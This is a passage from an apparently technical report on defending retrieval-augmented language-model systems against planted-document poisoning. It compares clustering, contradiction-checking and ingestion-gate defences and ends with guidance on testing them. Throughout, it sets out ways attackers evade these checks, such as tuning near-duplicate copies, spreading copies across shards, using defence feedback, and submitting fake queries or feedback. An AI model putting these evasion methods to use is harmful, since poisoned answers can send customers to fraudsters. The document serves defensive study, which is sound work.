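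Most of the protection comes from the clustering. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B and three planted passages, the attack success rate was 76% with five results and no defence. Clustering those five results reduced it to 8%, and the full method with ten results reduced it to 3%. Retrieving ten results without filtering them only reduced it to 74%. The extra passages mattered more for accuracy, which was 60% when filtering five results and 86% when filtering ten. Removing three passages out of five leaves the model only two.

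#### Attackers who try to avoid clustering

In one test, the attacker planted five passages written in two different groups, one of three and one of two. GuardRAG removed 99% of them and reduced the attack success rate from 76% to 6%. It removes only one cluster per query, so it could have removed at most 60% of the passages if the groups had formed separate clusters. The two groups must therefore have nearly always ended up in the same cluster, and the test provides little evidence about groups that are far enough apart to stay separate. If an attacker planted two such groups of three, GuardRAG would remove one and leave the other.

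A stronger attacker used feedback from the defence, writing 15 candidate passages for each question and searching for the five that clustered least while still ranking well. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the planted passages, and accuracy fell to 64%. The attack succeeded on 23% of the questions, compared with 77% without the defence, so GuardRAG still helped considerably. However, an attacker who can download the encoder and run the published method could carry out the same attack.

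### When honest passages agree

Legitimate passages that state the same fact can also form a tight cluster. Jiao and colleagues tested this without an attack, first on ordinary results, then after adding near-identical copies of correct passages, and finally after adding paraphrases of those passages. The last two columns show the average number of passages that GuardRAG removed per query.

| Results | Accuracy | Removed as duplicates | Removed as a cluster |
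|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| With added copies | 90% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With added paraphrases | 72% | 0.00 | 3.56 |

Added copies do little harm because the duplicate filter keeps one copy of each passage. Paraphrases differ too much for the filter to catch but are similar enough to cluster, so GuardRAG removes them together and accuracy drops by 18 percentage points.

The same thing can happen during an attack. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five planted passages gave the wrong county and four genuine ones gave the right one. All nine were about the same small town, and GuardRAG put them in one cluster and removed it. The only passage left was an apartment listing. The model still gave the correct answer, presumably from its training. The threshold for this query was 0.697, just below the cap of 0.702. If it had been slightly higher,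 GuardRAG would have left all five planted passages in place.

An attacker can exploit this weakness. Suppose Halden's help page, its manual and a retailer's site all explain the genuine refund procedure in their own words and form a cluster of three. A single fake notice in a different style stays outside the cluster, so GuardRAG removes the genuine pages and keeps the fake. If Halden has only one refund page, the attacker can create the cluster by posting accurate paraphrases of it, which a moderator would have no obvious reason to delete.

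### Deleting duplicates before counting them

GuardRAG's second step works against its fifth because the duplicate filter deletes identical copies before the software counts the members of each cluster, which removes the strongest sign of copying.

Suppose the ten results contain six exact copies of the fake Halden notice and four genuine passages. GuardRAG deletes five of the copies. The sixth is then a cluster of one, which is too small to remove, so GuardRAG passes it to the model with the genuine passages. If all ten results are copies, GuardRAG deletes nine and doesn't retrieve replacements, so the model receives only the fake notice. Even one remaining copy matters, because the first planted passage caused most of the damage in the test by Li, Guo and Xu.

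The published tests include copies of honest passages but not identical copies of planted ones. The nearest case is POISONCRAFT, an attack that writes five passages per question from one template. The average distance between these passages was 0.22 to 0.26, depending on the question set. The duplicate threshold corresponds to a distance of 0.20, so most of them were just different enough not to be removed as duplicates. GuardRAG then put them all in one cluster for every query. An attacker could therefore get a passage past the cluster removal by making the copies slightly more alike, so that duplicate removal leaves only one.

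When the software deletes duplicates, it should record how many passages each remaining one represents and use the total as the cluster's size. The six copies then count as six, which is enough for removal, and their size factor is log 7. The formula also needs a minimum value for σ, perhaps 0.1, because a single remaining passage has a σ of zero and would otherwise get an enormous score even if it represented only three legitimate copies. The software should also keep retrieving until it has ten distinct passages.

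If the copies count towards cluster size, GuardRAG may remove every copy of a correct passage. In the test with added copies, accuracy stayed at 90% because one copy of each correct passage survived. A high count should therefore prompt a check of who submitted the copies. If nobody can check, it is safer to keep one copy and give the cluster the weight of a single document.

### RAGDefender

RAGDefender, the defence by Kim and colleagues, first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted and then decides which ones they are. For questions that a single passage can answer, it makes the estimate as follows:

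1. It divides the passages into two clusters.
2. It finds the five most important words across all the passages, using a formula that weighs how often a word occurs against how many passages contain it.
3. It counts the passages that contain at least three of those words.
4. If that count is more than half of the passages, it takes the size of the larger cluster as the number planted. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller one.

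For questions that need several passages, the first stage estimates how many to remove by counting the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the overall level. The second stage uses that estimate to choose which passages to remove. If the estimate is six, it takes the 15 most similar pairs, because six passages form 15 pairs, and removes the six passages that are most prominent in them. The method doesn't delete duplicates first, so identical copies make the suspicious passages easier to find.

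The defence can work even when a large majority of passages are planted. On Natural Questions, with twenty planted passages for every five others, it reduced the attack success rate against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. The estimated number of planted passages averaged 21.4. Both stages are necessary. With thirty planted passages, the average success rate across six models was 34% with the first stage alone, 52% with the second alone and 5% with both.

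When the attacker made the planted passages less similar to one another, the attack succeeded 15% of the time on MS MARCO, compared with 97% without a defence. Kim and colleagues assume only that the retriever returns at least one honest passage. They note that performance may be inconsistent when the retriever returns more than ten passages, and they give no guarantee that planted passages will cluster.

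The defence took an average of 0.77 seconds per query without a graphics processor or any extra calls to a language model. For questions with a single-passage answer, the formula always flags at least one passage, even when none is planted. Kim and colleagues found that this did little harm when there was no attack. Gemini's accuracy fell by 2%, and the other models showed no measurable change.

That result may not hold for a company's index. In the Natural Questions test, each question had one passage with the answer and four that were only loosely related, so there was no group of genuine passages that agreed. If most of the results are genuine Halden refund pages, they will probably share words such as "Halden", "refund" and "heater". The rule would then treat these pages as planted because they form the larger cluster, and remove most of the useful results.

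### TrustRAG

TrustRAG divides the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings. It removes a group if its members are very similar in both meaning and wording. The check on wording matters because splitting any set in two leaves one group tighter than the other. Without that check, the filter kept only about half of the legitimate passages when there was no attack.

In the second stage, the language model generates text about the question from its internal knowledge. It compares this text with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict or look manipulative, and selects which source to rely on. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B and five retrieved passages.

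| Passages planted per question | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

TrustRAG does not assume that most passages are legitimate. Its first stage needs at least two planted passages to find a group, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave single planted passages to the second stage.

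The second stage depends on what the model learned in training. On HotpotQA, five planted passages filled nearly all the results and the first stage removed almost all of these passages, yet the model still answered 67% of the questions correctly. It must have answered most of them from memory. The second stage would be much less useful for a company's private documents, because no model has memorised facts such as the telephone number of Halden's refund line.

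Varied wording also weakens the first stage. On HotpotQA, that stage reduced the share of planted passages in the results from 99% to 1% for the original attack passages, but only from 88% to 50% for those written with more varied prompts. With both stages, the attack success rate was 4% for the original passages and 18% for the varied ones. The filter also removes legitimate passages when there is no attack. With BGE embeddings, it removed 12% of them on Natural Questions and 33% on MS MARCO.

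### ReliabilityRAG

ReliabilityRAG compares answers instead of embeddings. The language model answers the question from each passage alone, and the software drops passages that don't help answer it. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives these to the language model for the final answer. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. For example, if passages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent and so are 1, 2 and 5, it keeps 1, 2 and 3.

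The defence works well against a single planted passage. On questions about recent news, Shen and colleagues put one false passage among ten results. Without the defence, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 43% when the false passage came first and 17% when it came last. With the defence, it was 70% in both cases.

The method needs most of the passages to be honest. If the contradiction check makes no mistakes, all honest answers agree and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the largest consistent set is exactly the honest one. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for an imperfect check. If at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the check's error rates are low enough, the chance that any planted passage gets through falls exponentially as the number of passages grows. In simulations with ten passages and an imperfect check, the method was reliable with up to about three planted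 passages. This fits the results of Jiao and colleagues, whose attack success rate with GPT-4o rose from 16% with three planted passages to 46% with five.

The proof also assumes that the check's errors are independent, which is unlikely for copies. Identical passages should produce the same answer, so a check that misses a contradiction for one copy will probably miss it for all of them.

The defence helps the attacker once fake passages are in the majority. Six matching copies of the fake Halden notice outnumber four genuine passages, so the software removes the genuine ones. Deleting duplicates first helps in this case, because the six copies become one passage and the four genuine passages form the largest set. Six reworded copies would get past a duplicate filter, as Lee and Kim's benchmark showed for token overlap, and would still outnumber the genuine passages.

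#### Relying on rank

For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples of passages, gets an answer from each sample and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. In the tests, it drew 20 samples of two from 50 passages, giving each rank 90% of the weight of the one above. If planted passages have a share w of the total weight, a sample contains none of them with probability (1 − w)², which is more than half only if w is below 29%. Three planted passages at the top of the list have 27% of the weight and four have 35%, so most samples contain at least one planted passage when four are at the top.

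Shen and colleagues argue that attackers find it hard to reach the top of a web search, where search engines have fought manipulation for decades. The argument is much weaker for an index that ranks passages by similarity to the question, since an attacker can write copies that match the question. Outside web search, Shen and colleagues suggest using other signals, such as citation counts for academic papers. A company could use a list of trusted authors in the same way.

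### Is agreement a sign of honesty or of an attack?

GuardRAG, RAGDefender and TrustRAG treat close agreement among results as suspicious, while ReliabilityRAG treats it as support. The table shows how each method should handle ten results if it works as designed.

| Defence | Six identical fakes and four genuine passages | No attack, six honest paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG | One fake stays with the genuine passages | May remove all six |
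| RAGDefender | Removes all six fakes | Removes at least one passage, possibly most |
| TrustRAG | Removes all six fakes | May remove them if their wording is similar |
| ReliabilityRAG | Keeps the fakes and removes the genuine passages | Keeps all six |

Shen and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that planted passages form a separate cluster, because attackers will try to make them resemble honest ones. Jiao and colleagues found that they do cluster in existing attacks, with planted passages closer to one another than to honest ones in 896 of 900 cases. But most of those attacks were designed to make the passages rank highly and mislead the model, and the test with defence feedback shows that an attacker can weaken the pattern on purpose.

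Agreement alone can't settle which side is right. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give each document a trust score τ between 0 and 1. Their method chooses the scores to keep two kinds of penalty small:

- (τ₁ − τ₂)² for two documents that support each other
- (τ₁ + τ₂ − 1)² for two documents that contradict each other

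Replacing every score τ with 1 − τ leaves both penalties unchanged. A set of scores that marks the genuine notices as trustworthy and the fakes as untrustworthy therefore fits no better than the reverse.

Li and Chen break the tie with feedback from users. When someone marks an answer as wrong, the software traces it to the documents behind it and lowers their trust scores. It then follows links to lower the scores of documents that support them or come from the same source. One complaint about the fake refund number could thus lower the scores of all its copies, including those no customer has seen. But an attacker with many accounts can submit false feedback, so the operator should count only complaints from customers it can identify.

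## What checks at ingestion can and cannot detect

A check at ingestion, when a document enters the index, can act before a customer receives a wrong answer such as a fake refund number, but it has less information than a later check because nobody has searched for the document yet. It can catch a document that would appear for many different queries, or a group of close copies that arrive together. It has much more trouble detecting a few loosely similar documents aimed at one question.

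### Three places to run the check

An operator can check documents when they arrive, in a scheduled scan of the whole index, or when a query retrieves them.

| | On arrival | Scheduled scan | At query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure before the check | None, if documents stay hidden until it finishes | Up to the time between scans | None, if it finishes before the model answers |
| Cost in published tests | About 1 ms per new document | About 1 minute for 57,600 documents | Under 1 second to over 2 minutes per question |
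| Documents it can compare | The new batch and the existing index | The whole index | The retrieved results |
| Queries it can use | Stored queries | Stored and past queries | The current query and past ones |

If Halden scans its index once a day, a fake notice that arrives at a random time can be retrieved for an average of 12 hours before the scan. If Halden gets 100 refund questions a day, about 50 customers could receive the notice in that time.

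Scanning takes little compute and can link documents that arrived months apart, but an attacker who knows the method can write documents that the scan misses. When Jin and colleagues had a language model reword the planted documents to make them less alike, their scan missed 20% of them. When the attacker also knew the encoder and the settings, the scan missed 96%, and the attack succeeded on 37% of questions, compared with 39% without the scan.

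Query-time checks delay every answer. On one consumer graphics card, Jin and colleagues measured 8.4 seconds per question without a defence, 19.9 seconds with TrustRAG and 162.9 seconds with ReliabilityRAG. RAGDefender is much faster.

A check on arrival instead delays new documents. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured this delay with a backlog of documents waiting for a check that made no mistakes. They added six planted passages to 600 newsgroup posts and counted how often test queries retrieved one:

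| Policy | Planted passages retrieved (median) |
|---|---|
| No check | 49 |
| Visible while waiting for the check | 34 |
| Visible for at most one second, then hidden until checked | 7 |
| Hidden until checked | 0 |

The policy that hid documents until the check finished kept honest ones out of the results for 6.3 seconds. The other policies made them available within 3 milliseconds, but under the one-second limit, all six honest documents that the researchers tracked then disappeared before the check reached them. Five returned during the test, typically after about 5 seconds.

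A six-second delay hardly matters for refund pages, so a support index can keep documents hidden until the check finishes. A live news service might prefer a time limit. Either way, the result depends on the quality of the check. When Xu and colleagues tested a real detector, it caught 125 of 128 attacks of the type it was tuned for but only 4 of 64 attacks of another type, and it rejected 20% of legitimate documents.

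### The admission gate

A hub is the easiest target for a check on arrival, because it appears for so many queries. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, describe an admission gate that tests each document for this before it becomes searchable:

1. The operator stores a set of reference queries, called sentinels. The main tests used 5,571.
2. For each sentinel, the software records the similarity score of the tenth-best document in the index, which a new document has to beat.
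3. When a document arrives, the software calculates the share of sentinels for which it would enter the top ten.
4. If the share reaches a threshold, the document goes into quarantine for review.

Pathak and Sharma set the threshold at 0.07%, or about four sentinels, so that the gate would quarantine 1% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary documents.

On a collection of 100,000 mostly financial and medical documents, the gate detected every general hub and, at the main test setting, every hub aimed at one topic. These hubs were embeddings with no underlying text. Over five runs, the gate detected an average of 91% of hubs made from real but unreadable text.

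This gate still catches a hub that an attacker has split into a hundred copies to lower each copy's hub rate in a scan. The gate measures the first copy before any others are in the index, so that copy gets the full hub rate and goes into quarantine. The same then happens to the next copy.

The gate took about 3% of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document, with 0.18 milliseconds spent scoring the document and 0.72 milliseconds updating the sentinel scores. Computing the embedding took most of the remaining time.

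The gate's main weakness is that it also stops popular legitimate documents. It flagged only 1.1% of general overviews and definitions but 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that appeared for the most queries. The flagged hubs make up 0.86% of the collection. The gate flagged 1.2% of randomly chosen documents, so if that sample is representative, natural hubs account for about 70% of all false alarms. At Halden, the general page on refunds and returns would probably be flagged.

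#### Keeping the sentinels current

The gate can detect a hub only if the sentinels resemble the questions people ask. If Halden starts selling heat pumps, a planted document that appears for every heat-pump question may match no sentinels, because the operator chose them before Halden offered the product.

Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, calculates how often such a document reaches users if the software adds new sentinels from their queries. In this model, the software first observes some queries to recognise the new topic, then turns each later query into a sentinel. The number of times the document appears in results before the gate removes it is

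min(K, H + d)

K is the number of queries that could retrieve the document, H is the number that do so during the observation period, and d is the number of further matching sentinels the gate needs. For example, if K = 50, H = 3 and d = 14, the document appears 17 times. An operator can reduce this number by writing sentinel queries about heat pumps before the launch.

Running the gate continuously can also make search results worse. Pathak tested this on samples of 3,000 documents about COVID-19, using a standard measure that scores rankings higher when relevant documents are near the top. The score fell by 27% when the gate screened only new documents and by 45% when it also removed documents already in the index. This is a severe test because all 50 queries were about the same disease, so a useful document would match many of them. A company whose documents cover a narrow subject could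 have the same problem.

### Ten documents that pass one at a time

Pathak and Sharma didn't test the gate against attacks on a single question or attacks that use several documents together. They tested both two months later, in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026). A document that closely matches one question enters the top ten for few sentinels, so the gate usually admits it. An attacker can therefore aim ten such documents at the same question.

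In Pathak and Sharma's main test, the ten documents took an average of 9.96 of the ten places for the target question over five runs. They took 9.9 places in a working approximate index.

Pathak and Sharma tested the effect on answers by writing ten documents in ordinary language for each target question. Each document contained the question's wording and a meaningless code presented as the correct answer. The gate admitted all ten, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, repeated the code in 88% of its answers. It never did so without the planted documents. The test favoured the attacker somewhat, because the model had no genuine passages to read and no prior knowledge that contradicted the code.

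#### Checking documents as a group

Documents that pass individually may still look suspicious together. Pathak and Sharma added a burst check, which measures how similar each new document is to the others that arrive with it. They set its threshold to flag 1% of honest bulk uploads on a single topic. The check caught every group whose documents had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to one another.

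An attacker can get past the burst check by making the documents less alike. If they are too different, they no longer match the question well enough to be retrieved, but within an intermediate range they pass the check and are still retrieved. Pathak and Sharma therefore added a check for new documents that would appear for the same sentinels. With all the checks combined, an attacker using the best spacing between documents still took 4.5 of the ten places on average.

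Stricter checks didn't help. The attacker kept about 4.5 places at every false-positive rate up to 10%. The figure was 7.8 on a second collection of general web text, and ranged from 7.6 to 9.3 in a separate comparison of five encoders. Li, Guo and Xu found that even one planted passage can do much of the damage, so reducing the attacker's places from ten to four or five may not protect the answer.

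The 88% and the 4.5 places come from different tests. The documents that changed the answers were readable text, but they had to pass only the individual gate. They shared a question and a planted claim, so the burst check or a text comparison might well have caught them. The loose groups that passed the combined checks were embeddings, and Pathak and Sharma report no test in which readable documents passed all the checks and then changed the answers. Lee and Kim's passages varied in wording and still misled several models, which suggests that such documents are possible.

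### A limit on what embeddings can reveal

Pathak and Sharma argue that no better formula would solve the problem, because attack batches can look just like honest uploads. Their argument uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

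In this case, one distribution describes batches of attack documents and the other describes honest batches of the same size. Any check flags some set of possible batches. Its recall is the probability that an attack batch belongs to that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that an honest batch does. These two probabilities can't differ by more than the total-variation distance, so

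recall − false-positive rate ≤ total-variation distance

If the distance is 0.05 and the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the check catches at most 6% of attack batches on average. Catching 95% at the same false-positive rate would require a distance of at least 0.94.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definition and holds for any two distributions. Whether it rules out a useful check depends on how small an attacker can make the distance, and that has to be measured.

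The proof also covers only checks that use the embeddings of the new documents and the sentinels, so it does not establish the claim in the paper's summary that the attack defeats every ingestion-time filter. Other checks can use the text itself, text hashes, or records of who submitted each document and when.

Checking the text itself can catch changes that barely affect its embedding. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) changed a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, and the altered passage's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original's. Patil's system extracts amounts from the text and compares them with those in other documents. In a test based on US tax documents, it caught all 430 altered passages, whereas embedding-based defences missed 79% to 90%. The system relies on 120 handwritten patterns for government terms, so the result may not hold for other subjects. Telephone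 numbers are easy to extract, though, and a check could flag any new refund notice whose number isn't on Halden's list.

#### How realistic were the honest uploads?

Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack batches and thousands of honest ones to estimate how well the two can be told apart. Its inputs were the similarities within each batch, the spread of the embeddings and their position relative to the sentinels.

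The classifier perfectly separated attack documents from batches of real documents in the collection (AUC 1.00). The batches included very similar documents and documents on niche topics with few sentinels nearby. Pathak and Sharma considered this comparison unfair because the classifier could succeed from the attack documents' location alone. They therefore constructed honest uploads by moving the embeddings of real documents on one topic to the kind of location an attack would use. Against these, the AUC was 0.46, no better than guessing.

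The main result comes from a mixture of natural and constructed uploads. At a 1% false-positive rate across the whole mixture, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the constructed uploads. If it flagged no natural uploads, the constructed ones made up about 26% of the mixture (1% / 3.8%).

The 4.2% therefore depends heavily on how common such uploads are. Suppose a classifier separates attacks perfectly from all other honest uploads but can't separate them at all from those in the same location. If a share s of honest uploads is in that location, the classifier's highest possible recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 1%/s, capped at 100%.

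| Share of honest uploads where the attack sits | Highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 100% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 26% | 4% |

If fewer than one in a hundred honest uploads land in such a location, the operator can flag every upload there and catch every attack. Pathak and Sharma's natural batches suggest that such honest uploads were rare in their collection. But those batches came from documents already in the index, and an honest upload about a new product may well land where there are few sentinels. A help page that repeats a customer's question as its heading may also match that question as closely as an attack document does.

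The AUC of 0.46 doesn't prove that the total-variation distance is close to zero, either, because a classifier can also fail when it has the wrong features or too little data. The experiment is good evidence that checks of this kind can fail, but it doesn't establish that they catch only 4% of attacks in ordinary use. An operator could get a better estimate by running the checks on a few months of real uploads.

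### Using real queries

Pathak and Sharma propose waiting for information that appears only after ingestion. Their detector looks for results dominated by recently added documents, then counts how many different user queries retrieve the same group. Legitimate new material should appear for various questions about its topic, while documents aimed at one question should rarely appear for others.

The test used attacks on 300 questions and 300 honest uploads on new topics. The detector caught all the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and it did not flag 714 ordinary queries that had retrieved the honest uploads. If each query retrieved documents from only one upload, that is an average of 2.4 queries per upload, so the detector may have had to distinguish one query from two or three. An honest page that answers a rare question could easily look like an attack.

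The 100% and 4.2% figures also may not be directly comparable. It is unclear from the description whether the 300 honest uploads were in the same locations as the attacks. If they weren't, the detector had an easier task than the classifier.

Pathak and Sharma list four ways an attacker could get around the detector:

- The attacker can target a popular question, which real users ask in many forms, and accept fewer places in the results.
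- The attacker can spread the documents over several popular questions so that no group appears for only one.
- The attacker can add the documents slowly, so that the early ones no longer count as recent.
- The attacker can submit fake queries to make the documents seem widely useful.

The detector also runs periodically on past searches, so some users may receive the planted answer before the detector raises an alarm. For a question that people seldom ask, it has few past searches to analyze. Running it during each search would expose fewer users to the planted answer but increase response time.

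*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) scores each document by dividing its appearances in results for sensitive queries by its total appearances for sensitive and ordinary queries. A document that appears for nine sensitive queries and one ordinary query scores 0.9. This was the most consistent signal across the paper's collections. In a support index, however, a genuine refund page would also appear mostly for questions about refunds, so a high score would need to be combined with a second warning sign.

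### Checking where documents come from

Provenance, the record of where a document came from and who submitted it, can separate two documents with identical embeddings. If a refund notice comes from Halden's own account, its similarity to other notices matters less. But many honest documents come from unknown sources. Pathak and Sharma calculate that rejecting all untrusted sources keeps the false-positive rate at 1% only if the operator already trusts at least 99% of honest ones. An operator can meet that condition for a company's internal manuals, but not for a public forum.

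A stricter method is to keep a list of hashes for approved documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found this the most effective of its defences. The list blocked every planted passage but also excluded legitimate new amendments, which users of building regulations particularly need.

The filter also didn't cover the graph of facts that the system built from each document. In a test with an unapproved amendment, its wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of 16 cases. An operator therefore has to apply the approval check before the software makes summaries, graphs or anything else from a document.

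As Patil points out, an insider with a signing key can change a number in a document, sign it and pass any check that verifies only signatures. An attacker with a stolen account can do the same. Documents from trusted sources therefore still need some check on their content.

Softer rules have had modest results. Ceraku's *RAG-H* combined signatures, format checks and source reputation into a trust score, and also ranked documents by how well other documents supported them. In a collection of 300 cybersecurity documents, 90 of them planted, the median number of planted documents in the top five results fell from three to two. Answer accuracy also fell, partly because the system declined to answer more often, which the test counted as an error.

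Little research covers this stage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 64 papers mainly about attacks but only four mainly about protecting the stored collection or tracing bad answers to their sources.

After an attack, source records also let the operator remove related documents together. Xu and colleagues tested removing everything from the affected source, only the affected batches, or only the affected documents. All three eliminated every planted item, but the collateral removal of honest documents was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by document. Removal by document works only if the operator already knows exactly which documents are bad.

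### Split indexes

Large search systems often split an index into shards stored on different machines. If each shard checks only its own new documents, an attacker can spread a group of similar documents across them. Ten similar documents form 45 pairs. If they are spread evenly over four shards, only eight of those pairs are on the same shard and can be compared, and with ten shards there are none. A search normally combines the best results from all shards, so the ten documents still appear together in the answer.

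Pathak and Sharma found that the burst check missed even tight groups once each shard received at most one document from the group. A check across all shards still caught them. For exact copies, such a check is easy to set up by sending all documents with the same text hash to the same checking machine. Similar embeddings are harder to route this way, so the system needs either a central list of recent embeddings or a search across all shards for each new document.

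The burst check also misses copies uploaded at different times, because it compares only documents that arrive together. Searching the existing index for each new document would find earlier copies, but it would add one search per document, and groups of less similar documents could still get through.

The group checks took 0.29 milliseconds per document, adding about 10% to the 2.97 milliseconds needed to insert it into the index. The check time doesn't grow with the size of the index. These figures exclude computing the embedding, which took about 26 milliseconds in the earlier gate tests, so the increase in total processing time would be closer to 1%. Waiting for a batch to fill may take much longer than the check. If the operator makes documents searchable during that wait, users can retrieve planted ones before the check runs.

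## Testing the defence before relying on it

Published detection rates depend on the encoder, the documents and the attack, so an operator has to test a defence on a copy of its own index. The test should count both the honest documents the defence removes and the planted ones it misses. The operator should set a limit on false alarms before looking at the detection rate, because someone who sees the rate first will be tempted to accept more false alarms to improve it.

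### Building the attack sets

The operator picks perhaps 50 real customer questions and writes a false answer to each. It then checks how the system answers them without an attack. In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues dropped every question to which the system already gave the attacker's answer, so that the system's own mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

Each question needs groups of exact, lightly edited, templated and reworded copies. Group sizes of 2, 3, 6, 10, 20 and 100 are a reasonable choice because GuardRAG never removes a group of two, ten copies can fill a list of ten results, and a hundred can hide a hub. The operator adds each group once in a single batch and once spread over several weeks of ordinary uploads. Replaying old uploads with their recorded arrival times avoids the wait.

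Four kinds of copy, six sizes and two schedules make 48 combinations, so testing 50 questions requires 2,400 groups. The software should add a few groups at a time and remove them before adding the next, because thousands of planted documents would change what is normal for the index.

A further test set with a single planted document per question is useful for showing how much harm remains if the defence reduces every group of near-duplicates to one document. Another useful set comes from a tester who knows the encoder, the method and the thresholds, since GuardRAG did much worse against an attacker who had feedback from it.

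### Building the honest sets

The honest sets should contain the legitimate documents that are easiest to mistake for an attack:

- syndicated news
- document versions, such as five editions of a heater manual that differ in a few numbers
- forms, such as warranty claims that customers fill in from one template
- a bulk upload on one topic, such as forty help pages for a new range of heat pumps
- independent reports that agree, such as a help page, a retailer's page and a forum answer that all give the genuine refund number in their own words

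Real documents are better for testing than generated ones. The operator should also record how often each kind is uploaded, because that can affect how useful a check at ingestion is.

Tests often leave out the last kind, which can change the result substantially. Zhang and colleagues tested TrustRAG on Natural Questions against the version of Zou and colleagues' attack that needs no access to the retriever, and TrustRAG wrongly flagged 3% of honest passages. After they added five correct passages per question to the collection, it wrongly flagged 94%, and with thirty, 99%.

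The 3% is weak evidence in any case, because planted passages filled about 96% of the results and left only around 20 honest ones across all 100 questions. The added passages were a hard test, since one language model wrote them all and each began with the target question, but a company's FAQ page may look much the same.

### Fixing the false-positive rate first

The operator runs the defence on the honest sets alone and adjusts the thresholds until the false-positive rate is acceptable in every set, because the average across sets can be low even when the rate in one set is high. For example, if each of the five sets has 300 groups and the defence wrongly flags 30 groups of agreeing reports and nothing else, the average rate is 2%, but the rate for agreeing reports is 10%.

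Small samples are also misleading. If a test on 300 groups produces no false alarms, the false-alarm rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the test covers only 50 groups, that limit rises to about 6%. The groups have to be separate cases, because 300 reprints of one story test the defence only once.

The operator should choose the thresholds on half of the honest groups and confirm the rate on the other half, keeping all versions of a story, form or manual in the same half. The operator then runs the attack sets with the same thresholds. If the defence finds 45 of 50 attack groups, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%.

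The operator has to repeat the whole procedure whenever the encoder changes. A new news feed, a new product range or a large increase in the number of documents is also a reason to repeat it. Rerunning only the honest sets every month would reveal a rising false-positive rate early, and it takes little compute because the clustering needs no language model.

### What each measure shows and hides

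| Measure | Shows | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | Share of planted groups that the defence detects | How many copies it missed in each group |
| Honest documents removed | Damage to legitimate publishers | Whether other pages contain the same information |
| Attacker's share of the top-k | Places that planted documents still hold | How persuasive those documents are |
| Attack success rate | Share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer | Whether the other answers are correct |
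| Accuracy on clean queries | Cost of the defence on an ordinary day | How the defence performs under attack |
| Answers neither correct nor the attacker's | Refusals and other errors | Whether the attack or the defence caused them |

Studies can use the same name for different measures of attack success. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful if the system retrieves at least one planted document, whatever answer it then gives. A defence that cuts ten retrieved copies to one would not improve the result on this measure, even though it may make the system much less likely to give the attacker's answer.

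### A defence that looks better than it is

Suppose Halden tests a defence on 200 customer questions. It runs the system four times, with and without planted copies and with and without the defence. These are the invented results:

| Answers | No attack, no defence | No attack, defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91% | 68% | 28% | 65% |
| Attacker's | 0% | 0% | 64% | 3% |
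| Neither | 9% | 32% | 8% | 32% |

The defence cuts the attack success rate from 64% to 3%, but on a day without an attack, Halden loses 23 correct answers in every hundred because of it. A report that gave only the attack success rate would miss this loss. In the last row, nearly a third of the answers are neither correct nor the attacker's, with or without an attack, so the defence is probably removing the genuine refund pages.

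Whether Halden should use the defence depends on how common attacks are. If attackers target a fraction *a* of the questions, the system answers (91 − 63*a*)% of them correctly overall without the defence and (68 − 3*a*)% with it. The defence increases the number of correct answers only if *a* is above 38%.

But sending a customer to a fraudster is worse than failing to answer. If it does as much harm as twenty failed answers, the defence is worthwhile once about 2% of questions are under attack. Halden would still do better to first find out which honest pages the defence removes and stop it from removing them.

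The next table shows real results of this kind from the 2025 benchmark. They are for TrustRAG against the same version of Zou and colleagues' attack, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. Each cell lists the shares of correct answers, attacker's answers and other answers, in that order.

| Question set | No defence | TrustRAG | Correct with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27%, 62%, 11% | 68%, 5%, 27% | 82% |
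| HotpotQA | 13%, 81%, 6% | 60%, 6%, 34% | 92% |
| SQuAD | 8%, 91%, 1% | 49%, 7%, 44% | 93% |

During the attack, TrustRAG clearly helped, but 44% of its answers on SQuAD were neither correct nor the ones the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues found in TrustRAG's logs that its first stage often removed every retrieved passage, even when none were malicious.

The collections with added correct passages show the loss of accuracy more directly. With thirty such passages per question and no defence, the attack succeeded on only 3% of Natural Questions targets. TrustRAG left that figure at 3% and reduced accuracy from 89% to 73%. These collections also show why a test needs an undefended run on the same documents. Without any defence, adding five correct passages per question cut the attack's success from 62% to 11%, and a team that tested only the defended system might have credited the defence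 with that improvement.

### Planted documents that are not near-duplicates

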